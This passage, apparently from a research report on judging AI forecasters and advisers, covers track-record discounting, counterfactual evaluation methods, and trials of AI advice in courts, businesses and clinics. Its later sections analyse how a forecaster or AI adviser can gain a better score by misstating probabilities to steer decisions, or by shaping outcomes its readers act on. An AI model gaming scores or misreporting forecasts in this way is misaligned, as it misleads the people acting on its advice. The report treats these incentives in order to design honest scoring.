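Here n is the number of questions the successor has answered, and k is the number of questions that the old record is worth as evidence about the successor. It is

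k = σ²/(s² + τ²),

where σ is the typical luck in the edge on one question, s is the standard error of the old record, and τ is how much an update typically changes the true edge.

Suppose the old version beat the market by 0.010 over 750 questions and σ is 0.1, so s is about 0.0037. If updates typically change the edge by 0.005 in either direction, k is about 260. The successor then answers 100 questions and trails the market by 0.005. The new result gets a weight of 100/360, or about 28%, so the estimated edge is about 0.006. Ignoring the old record would give −0.005, while treating both versions as one system would give about 0.008.

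The old record's value falls quickly if updates make large differences or come often. The table shows how many questions the same 750-question record would be worth after one update and after seven. A developer that adopted every new leader would make about seven updates a year.

| Typical change in edge per update | Worth after one update | Worth after seven updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 577 | 242 |
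| 0.005 | 261 | 53 |
| 0.010 | 88 | 14 |

If updates typically change the edge by 0.005, even an endless record of the old version gives no more evidence about its successor than testing the successor on 400 questions would.

τ is hard to estimate, but Metaculus's template bots offer a way, because their prompt stays nearly constant. An evaluator could measure how much scores changed across many pairs of successive models, then subtract the variation that luck would produce. The pairs above range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 13.5, and there are too few of them to settle on a figure. A switch to another company's model or a rewritten scaffold probably calls for a larger τ than a minor revision. The formula also assumes that an update is as likely to make the system worse as better. If successors are usually better, the evaluator can add the expected gain to the old edge.

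### New subjects and higher stakes

A record can also stop applying when the questions change. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's bot team went from 8.9 points behind its Pros to 20.0 points behind. In that time, Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions to a tournament that had only yes-or-no questions. The bots were 14.8 points behind on the yes-or-no questions alone, so the new question types may explain nearly half of the apparent decline. Metaculus also suggests that the Pros had improved with practice as a team.

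Evaluators can use reweighting to check whether a change in the mix of questions explains a change in scores. They score each type of question separately, then average those scores in the proportions of the new set. With their accuracy from a year earlier, the bots would have trailed by about 18.7 points on spring 2026's mix of question types. They actually trailed by 1.25, so the mix explains little of that improvement. Dominus made a similar correction for the superforecasters, whose questions differed from the AI systems' in how certain the market forecasts already were. This raised the superforecasters' edge only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

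Reweighting works only if the old record includes enough questions of each kind. Suppose a system has given a 70% chance to 90 economic events, of which 65 happened, and to six disease outbreaks, of which two happened. The system looks well calibrated overall, because 67 of the 96 events happened, or 70%. But a health department would care about the outbreaks, only a third of which happened, and six forecasts are too few to show whether that was bad luck. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination are hard to apply to forecasts with mixed topics and time horizons.

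The shrinkage formula also works for a new subject if τ measures how much a system's edge typically differs between subjects. A system with no outbreak forecasts would start with a heavily discounted version of its economic record, and its first outbreak forecasts would count for more.

An average score is less useful when the stakes are higher, because it reveals little about the worst errors. Tournaments may even leave some of these out. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the range the question allows, so bots aren't penalized for their worst answers. One developer in the 2025 tournament reported that its biggest loss came from a mistake over units of millions. Users have no software to reject such answers, so before relying on a system for a high-stakes decision, they should ask to see its rejected and failed forecasts as well as its average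 score.

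## How can advice be judged when only the chosen action's outcome is seen?

Outcomes can be used to test advice only about the action someone takes. If a firm follows an AI system's advice to enter the Indian market and makes a profit, nobody learns whether it would have made more by staying out. The result that the action not taken would have had is called the counterfactual outcome.

Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) states the difficulty in general terms. A unit u, such as a firm, a patient or a plot of land, has two potential results, Yₜ(u) under action t and Y꜀(u) under action c. The effect of choosing t over c is the difference, Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Nobody can observe both results on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

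Because only the chosen action's outcome is seen, an adviser can have a perfect forecasting record and still give bad advice. Suppose an AI system gives a firm a 70% chance of a profit if it expands and a 40% chance if it cuts prices. The firm expands, so only the 70% forecast can be checked against an outcome. If the system is always right about the actions it recommends but too pessimistic about the alternatives, some of its recommendations will be wrong, but its record will show no errors.

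Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would otherwise have stayed as it was. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on concludes that the switch did it, but would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. A firm makes the same assumption, which it cannot test, when it compares this year's profits with last year's. The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units, some exposed to t and others to c, rather than the effect on one. Most of the methods below do this, so they can grade an adviser over many decisions but can't show that any one recommendation was right.

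### Judging a decision by its luck

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, a habit called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

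The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome. In 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in their outcome, students rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs and the failure higher in 9%. In other experiments, with money gambles, students also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly.

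In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found a gap of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the case. Even the participants who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64.

Outcomes are sometimes useful for judging decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who knows less than the decision maker can reasonably take a bad outcome as a hint that the decision maker ignored a risk. Outcomes can also improve estimates of the odds, but only over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows what it contains. One success is weak evidence about an adviser, as one outcome is about a forecaster, so an advertisement featuring a satisfied customer gives a buyer almost no evidence about an AI adviser.

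### Reweighting past decisions

A firm's own history often includes cases where it did what a new adviser would have recommended. Suppose a company has dealt with 1,000 late-paying customers, sending a letter (action A) to 80% of them and phoning the other 20% (action B), chosen at random. A new AI adviser always recommends phoning. The company can estimate how many customers would have paid if it had followed this adviser, using a method called inverse propensity weighting:

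1. Keep only the cases where the company did what the adviser would have recommended. Here these are the 200 customers it phoned.
2. Weight each case by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the company would take that action. The probability of a call was 20%, so each phoned customer counts five times, standing in for four similar customers who got letters.
3. Add up the weighted results and divide by the total number of cases. If 120 of the 200 paid, the estimate is 120 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or 60%.

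In this simple case the company could have divided 120 by 200, but the weights matter if its choices depended on the customer. Suppose half the customers were small businesses, and the company phoned 10% of those and 30% of the large ones. It phoned 50 small customers, of whom 45 paid, and 150 large ones, of whom 75 paid. The simple average is still 60%, but small customers were phoned less often and paid more often when phoned. With the weights, each small customer it phoned counts ten times and each large one three and a third times, which raises the estimate to 70%.

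The general formula, as Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give it, is

estimated value = (1/n) Σ r × I / p,

where n is the number of past cases, r is the result, p is the propensity of the action taken, and I is 1 if the adviser would have recommended that action and 0 if not.

The weights increase the effect of chance on the estimate. With 200 randomly chosen calls out of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the 60% estimate is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points if the company had phoned everyone. If it had phoned only ten customers, each would count 100 times and the standard error would be about 24 points. If it had never phoned anyone, step 1 would leave no cases and step 2 would mean dividing by zero, however many letters the company had sent. The method therefore can't evaluate advice to do something entirely new, which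 may be what a client most wants from an adviser.

The company also has to know the propensities. Dudík and colleagues consider this the easier part, because people usually understand how their own past choices were made, and a website's software may record the odds of showing each advertisement. Managers rarely keep such records. If they phoned the customers who had sounded friendly and didn't write down why, the estimate will make phoning look better than it is, and the company won't be able to detect the error from its data. A company that expects to evaluate advisers later can choose at random in a small share of routine cases and record the odds.

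### Adding a model of the missing outcomes

Another option, the direct method, is to build a statistical model that predicts the result of each action for each customer, then average its predictions for the actions the adviser recommends. These estimates are less affected by luck, but the model's predictions may be wrong, especially for actions the company rarely took.

Dudík and colleagues combine the two methods in a doubly robust estimate. For each case, they start with the model's prediction for the recommended action. If the company took that action, they subtract the prediction from the actual result, divide the difference by the propensity, and add that to the prediction.

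Suppose the model predicts that 70% of customers will pay after a call, but the true figure is 60%. A customer who got a letter counts as 0.7. A customer who got a call and paid counts as 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, and one who got a call and did not pay counts as 0.7 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.8. A single customer's value can be below 0 or above 1, but the values average 0.6, so the results of the calls correct the model's error.

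The method's main advantage is that its average error is the product of the errors in the model and the propensities, so the estimate is right on average if either is exactly right. If the company also misremembers its propensity for calls as 25% when it was 20%, the direct method gives 70%, inverse propensity weighting gives 48%, and the doubly robust estimate is 62%. The doubly robust estimate is also usually less noisy than inverse propensity weighting. With correct propensities and the flawed model above, its standard error is about 3.5 points instead of 5.

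Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets in which the right answer was known for every case. To imitate a real history, they hid the results of all but one randomly chosen action per case, and they repeated this 500 times. The direct method was badly biased. The other two were right on average, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. However, the researchers knew the propensities exactly, which few companies do. The doubly robust method also can't evaluate advice to do something nobody has tried, because no case would receive a correction and the estimate would just be the model's guess.

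### Selective labels

Sometimes the outcome can be seen only if one particular action is chosen. American judges learn whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before trial only if they release that person. This is the selective labels problem, and it also affects lenders, who never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) when they compared an algorithm with judges, because they could not score the algorithm on defendants it would have released but the judge had jailed. Assuming that those defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files is risky, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file.

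Researchers have used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants and strict judges release 800. Because assignment is nearly random, the two groups of defendants should be alike. The researcher starts with the 900 people the lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record, and has the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest to jail as well. That leaves 800 released, as many as under the strict judges, so the researcher can compare how many people in each group of 800 committed crimes.

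With this and other corrections, the algorithm in one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. No court had tried the policy. The comparison can test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judges, but not one that would release people whom every judge jails. Judges may also care about outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular.

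The same kind of evidence can show whether people improve on the advice they receive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random when to overrule it.

### Bounds

A company that doesn't know why its managers phoned some customers and not others can still work out the best and worst cases for each policy. Suppose it phoned 200 customers, of whom 120 paid, and sent letters to the other 800, of whom 400 paid. If it had phoned everybody, anywhere from none to all of those 800 might have paid, for a total of 120 to 920 customers, or 12% to 92%. By the same reasoning, 40% to 60% would have paid if it had written to everybody. The ranges overlap, so the company can't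 tell from these data which policy is better.

Stronger assumptions narrow these ranges, but more data of the same kind would not, because each range is as wide as the share of cases in which the company did something else. If the company assumes its managers phoned the customers most likely to respond, then at most 60% of the others would have paid after a call, which lowers the upper limit for phoning from 92% to 60%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting such ranges so that readers can see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

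### Randomising who sees the advice

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing at random which cases get advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not see it in 943 others. The law would not let software decide, but the trial could go ahead because the judge made the final decision in every case.

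The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have returned anyway. We can't observe the second kind of mistake, but we can still estimate how many mistakes the advice prevents overall. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 550 return to court and 150 don't. With advice, the judge releases 720, of whom 580 return and 140 don't. Let N be the number in each group who would return if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same for both groups. The judge makes 150 + (N − 550) mistakes without advice and 140 + (N − 580) with it. N cancels when we subtract, so the advice has prevented about 40 mistakes.

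In the real trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made no fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the algorithm acting alone, which nobody had tried. Among the cases without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and demanded cash from 89 whom the algorithm would have released. Suppose that 30 of the 195 missed court. The judge would have been wrong about those 30 and the algorithm about the other 165, so the algorithm would have made 135 more mistakes in this group. Nobody saw how the 89 would have behaved if released without cash bail, but even if the algorithm was right about all of them, it would still have made 46 more mistakes overall than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated tighter bounds using the cases with and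 without advice, and found that the algorithm alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model they tested also did worse than the judge.

These results are less favourable than those of Kleinberg and colleagues, but the two studies compared different things. Kleinberg and colleagues gave their algorithm the same number of jail places as the judges. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge didn't see its advice, while the judge imposed it in 25%. If most arrestees would return to court anyway, a harsher policy will make more mistakes, unless the evaluator treats a missed court date as much worse than needless bail. An adviser's grade therefore depends partly on how the evaluator weighs the two kinds of mistake.

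### Trials of AI advisers in business

The same design can test an AI adviser that recommends many different actions. The evaluator compares clients who have the adviser with clients who don't, and doesn't need to know what either group would have done otherwise.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an early trial of this kind with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. It lasted from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, to control for two effects: people who have been given something may report better results out of politeness, and any advice prompts owners to think about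 their business. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over two months, and 97% answered every survey.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost nearly 10% of their revenue and profits, a statistically significant loss. The more successful half seem to have gained about 15%, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

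Otis and colleagues first suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead concludes that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to follow different parts of it. The trial's estimate of the effect of access to the adviser is more secure than its explanation of that effect. The trial used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the results are better evidence about how owners use advice than about how good AI advice is now. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a similar trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala.

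### Trials of AI advisers in medicine

Medical trials can check advice against more reliable evidence than a business owner's report of profits. Two recent trials show that expert approval of AI advice can be a poor predictor of its effects.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The study included 660 patients, but the researchers used only 491 for the ratings, because a software error had shown physicians the original plan first in all the earlier cases.

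This design comes unusually close to observing two options for one person, although neither plan was carried out, so their effects on the patient remained unknown. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia were consistent with their judgment. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, with no significant increase in the illness detected.

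The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues explain that reviewers who see only the notes can judge whether a plan fits the notes, but not what the health worker failed to notice or write down. An AI system can make a plan fit the notes better without having any more information about the patient.

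A similar gap appeared in Kenya, where Penda Health runs clinics with an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as rated by physicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinicians and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Experts again preferred the notes and treatment plans of the clinicians who had the tool.

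Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. The trial recorded only 196 failures, so it could miss a worthwhile benefit. If the tool prevented one failure in eight, a trial would need about 92,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and even more after allowing for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Epocrates, a medical reference service, estimates that detecting modest gains would take over 100,000 patients.

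One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she caught a child's illness because of the tool, and that without it the child "would have just gone home." She may well be right, but she is judging an outcome she could not observe. The trial was designed to weigh such cases against any in which the advice did harm. Its results are already dated, because the tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced several times before the trial was published in June 2026.

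### Decisions that do not repeat

These methods all need many decisions that are similar enough to average. Suppose good advice raises a firm's chance of succeeding in a new market from 50% to 60%. A trial would need about 770 market entries, half of them with the advice, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. A firm that enters a new market every two years would take about 1,500 years to make that many.

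A company that sells AI advice could judge it better by pooling results across clients, since one system can advise hundreds of firms at once and a human consultant can't. But the average may hide opposite effects on different clients, as it did among the Kenyan businesses. A move into a new market can also take years to pay off, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling also requires that one client's result not depend on what the others do, and if the system advises 300 firms to enter the same market, they will compete with one another.

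Evaluators cannot pool cases for the choices on which people may want advice most. Mergers between two of a country's largest banks, decisions to join a military alliance and responses to a new pandemic are rare, and their circumstances differ too much to average the results. Evaluators also cannot assign half of a set of comparable countries to join an alliance. A historian can compare two cases, but only by making Holland's assumption that the same choice would have led to the same outcome in both, which is hard to defend for wars and mergers. Some strategic choices do not even have a measurable outcome.

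A large decision may still include smaller ones that repeat. The philanthropists who want to end colds will choose between vaccines, sprays and air cleaning only once or twice, but they may decide on hundreds of grant applications. They could fund some of the borderline applications at random, record each one's chance of being funded, and later estimate how well an AI adviser would have chosen among them. That would test the adviser's judgment of individual projects, but it wouldn't show whether the money should have gone to colds.

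## How can forecasts be scored when they influence what happens?

The proof that honesty earns the best expected Brier score assumes that forecasters can't affect the event. But people act on forecasts. A forecast may determine which of several actions someone takes, or change the event it describes. In either case, a forecaster can sometimes earn a better score by being dishonest.

### When the forecast chooses the action

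Suppose a firm has to launch one of two products, A or B, and asks an adviser how likely each is to succeed. The adviser knows that A has a 60% chance and B has a 10% chance. The firm will launch the product with the higher forecast and pay the adviser more the lower that forecast's Brier score is. If the adviser is honest, the firm launches A and the expected score is 0.24. If the adviser says 5% for A and 10% for B, the firm launches B and the expected score is 0.09. The firm never tests the false 5%, because it never launches A. After a hundred such decisions, the adviser will probably have a well-calibrated record and a very good score, and the firm will have launched the worse product every time.

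Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Decision Scoring Rules* that any reward for accuracy alone favours actions whose results are easy to predict, including actions that are sure to go badly.

Measuring the adviser's edge over a baseline doesn't remove the problem, as research on decision markets shows. In these markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the decision maker opens a separate prediction market for each option, chooses the option with the best price, and cancels all trades in the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, and will earn money only for improving the forecast for the developer who is hired.

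If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they agreed with the market about B. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast down to 65%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to improve the Brier score by 0.01. The manager cancels the trades on B, so the expert loses nothing by lying. Hiring A instead of B lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

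Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They found that a manager who always takes the best-looking option can still pay a single expert so that it is in the expert's interest to name the option that is actually best. When several experts forecast in turn, as in a market, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert.

### Why every option needs some chance

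Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the manager choose partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of the choice. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. The honest expert now has a 10% chance of being scored on A, but that score is multiplied by ten, so the expected gain is still 0.01. Lying about B raises the chance that the manager hires A to 90%, but A's score is then divided by 0.9, so the expected gain is again 0.01. The lie also causes an expected loss of 0.0225 on B, because the manager might still hire B. Dividing by the probability works like the weights in inverse propensity weighting.

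They also prove that no scheme can work without the random element. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire A, and two experts agree about B but disagree about A. Any given report would earn both experts the same amount on average, because their pay can't depend on how A would have done. A report that is better for one expert is therefore better for the other too, so at least one of them has no reason to be honest about A.

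Payments grow as the random choice becomes rarer. Suppose the expert earns $10,000 times the improvement in the Brier score. Raising the forecast that A will finish on time from 60% to 70% earns $700 if A does and costs $1,300 if A doesn't. If the manager had a 1% chance of hiring A, these sums would be $70,000 and $130,000. Few experts would accept such a gamble, although the theory assumes that they don't mind risk. The manager's budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each option. If the manager might owe $1,000 on an option before dividing by its probability, and can afford $20,000, that option needs at least a 5% chance.

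Chen and colleagues doubt that managers would keep a promise to occasionally hire the slower developer, calling it "simply not credible behavior". Their doubt seems right for a single important hire, and even more so for a merger. The problem is smaller for repeated, low-stakes decisions, such as which borderline grant applications to fund. It would also be awkward to turn Chen and colleagues' payments into contracts that people can buy and sell. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version that uses such contracts and gives the same expected payoff, though individual payoffs may be spread differently.

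### Paying the adviser in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume instead that the firm will always follow the recommendation, and ask what payment would make the adviser honest. Their answer is to give the adviser shares in the result, or to sell them at a price per share that rises with the number bought.

For the two products, suppose each share pays $1 if the launched product succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who recommends A, with its 60% chance, will buy shares until the price reaches 60 cents. The 60 shares cost $18.30 and should pay $36 on average, for a gain of $17.70. An adviser who recommends B would buy ten shares and expect to gain 45 cents. The adviser does best by recommending A, and the firm can infer from the number of shares bought that A's chance of success is 60%.

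The firm learns much less from this scheme than from a full set of forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, besides the recommendation itself, the firm can reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected gain. If a product could make a fortune, break even or bankrupt the firm, no payment can also reward an honest estimate of the chance of bankruptcy without distorting the recommendation. The firm also can't let advisers bet against the project, because someone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend the worst option. And an adviser without useful information still expects to gain from the shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing the reward on how much the firm would have paid in advance for the adviser's information.

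These schemes assume that the adviser cares only about the payment. An adviser who earns a commission if the firm chooses A has another reason to exaggerate A's prospects. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) proposes extra payments that offset such interests, so that the adviser's total reward works like an ordinary proper score. In the simplest case, a firm could match a $500 commission on A by paying the adviser $500 if it chooses B. The firm has to know about the commission to do this.

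### What a conditional price measures

Even if every trader is honest, the prices in a decision market may be a bad guide to action. The price for an option is a forecast of what will happen if the decision maker takes it, and that depends partly on why the decision maker would take it.

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being in hidden trouble, and only its board knows which. The board replaces the chief executive 10% of the time if the company is sound and 90% of the time if it is in trouble. Replacement raises the chance of a profit in both cases, from 70% to 75% in a sound company and from 20% to 30% in a troubled one. But most companies that replace their chief executive are in trouble, so the correct prediction-market price is 44% for "profit if replaced" and 69% for "profit if kept". A shareholder who attributed this difference to the decision would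 wrongly conclude that replacement makes a profit less likely.

Deciding at random helps here too. If the board sometimes decided by lottery, and trades counted only in those cases, traders could infer nothing about the company from the decision. The correct prices would then be 66% for replacing the chief executive and 60% for keeping them.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the event. Suppose a health agency tells each of 100 towns that it has a 60% chance of an outbreak, which is correct if nobody acts. The towns close their schools, and only 20 have outbreaks. The warnings get a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast for every town would get, although they prevented about 40 outbreaks.

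Sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. So a forecast above 50% leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to a wave.

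Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome under each possible action. For example, the forecast "A wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct whatever the government does. The health agency could forecast a 60% chance if schools stay open and 20% if they close, and would score 0.16 in towns that closed them. Climate scientists forecast temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

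This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action, and nothing else drives both the action and the outcome. The first condition fails if the forecast frightens people into staying at home whether or not the schools close. The second failed in the chief executive example, where hidden trouble led to both the replacement and the losses. Conditional forecasts also tempt the adviser to steer the decision again, because a forecast for an action not taken is never scored. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can therefore still reward dishonesty, and that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a share of the decision maker's gain solves this.

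Another option is to forecast over a period too short for people to react. Some researchers did this for Covid, but such forecasts aren't much use as warnings because they come too late to act on.

### Stable forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. It calls a model stable if it is the best possible one for the data that result from using it, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

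Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a start-up raising money from investors who read forecasts. Suppose its chance of success is 65% if the forecast is 50%, and rises a quarter of a point for every point the forecast rises. A forecaster who first says 50% sees that 65% of such start-ups succeed and switches to 65%. The success rate then rises to 68.75%, and the forecaster updates again. If this continues, the forecast and the success rate converge on 70%, which is the stable forecast because it matches the success rate it produces.

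The forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating. The stable forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but a forecast of 80% would raise the chance of success to 72.5% and lower the expected score to 0.205, which is better. The expected score for a forecast p and a true probability q is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), but the forecaster can now change the second term. Exaggerating adds a little to the first term but lowers the second by more, because it makes the event more certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts have influence, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. It also shows that if the influence is limited, scores for yes-or-no questions can make the best report almost honest, but that this is impossible for questions with more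 than two outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only an estimate of the first term. For example, if the same forecast p applies to two independent start-ups, an evaluator can multiply the two errors, (p − x₁)(p − x₂), where each x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of this product is (p − q)², so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more certain. The method needs at least two similar cases, so it can't score a forecast about a single war or election.

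In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts can't generally be accurate, because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast can still exist. If the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the probability it produces. The Covid example has no such forecast because the government's response jumps at 50%.

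Even if a stable forecast exists, retraining may not find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining will find it if the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the Covid example, a model retrained after every wave would alternate forever between forecasting a wave and forecasting none.

### Good records without insight

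Perdomo and colleagues also describe a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can build a good forecasting record this way without knowing anything about its customers.

Suppose every applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate and a 30% chance at the high rate. The bank's model forecasts 30% for customers with odd account numbers and 10% for the rest, and the bank charges the first group the high rate. Both forecasts prove correct. The model is calibrated and seems to discriminate between good and bad customers, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.16 for always forecasting the average default rate. A system that correctly forecasts 60% when the market's forecast is 50% has the same edge of 0.01. The model is also stable, because customers with odd numbers do default more often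 in the new data. The bank could discover that account numbers don't predict default by charging a random tenth of applicants the normal rate whatever the forecast. Among those applicants, the two groups would default equally often.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, however people respond to them. The method relies on random choice, as Foster and Vohra's did. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but someone who chooses at random between 50% and just above 50% will be right on average. Perdomo writes that the forecaster would seem to anyone checking the record to be "just a great predictor", with no influence on the data.

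Yet that forecaster has a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst available. Someone who always said 0% would score 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time, and someone who always said 100% would score the same. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer events as well as match them. But the Brier score is equally good whichever way the forecaster steers them. If the event is a bank failure, a forecaster could score 0.01 by preventing nearly every failure or by causing nearly every one.

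A forecaster's aims therefore matter as much as the score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes trying to be accurate from trying to bring about a particular outcome, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that don't.

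### AI forecasters with many readers

An AI system's influence could be much greater than one person's, because thousands of people may act on the same forecast. The trials in Dane County and Kano measured how much advice changed people's decisions. There seems to be much less evidence on how much AI forecasts move markets, and most work on performative prediction is theory or simulation.

Models may also learn from data that earlier models helped to produce. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a proof that retraining a generative model on its own output stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the retraining of language models to the same idea of stability. Even if a forecasting model stabilized, it would still be unclear whether it had learned about the world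 or about people's reactions to earlier models.

Developers can test for influence by sealing their forecasts on a random half of the questions until the outcomes are known and publishing the rest immediately. Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so a larger edge on the published half would point to influence. The test takes many questions. If luck typically moves the edge on one question by 0.1 and influence adds 0.01 to the average edge, each half would need about 1,600 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the influence.

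## What can be checked while a long-range forecast is still open?

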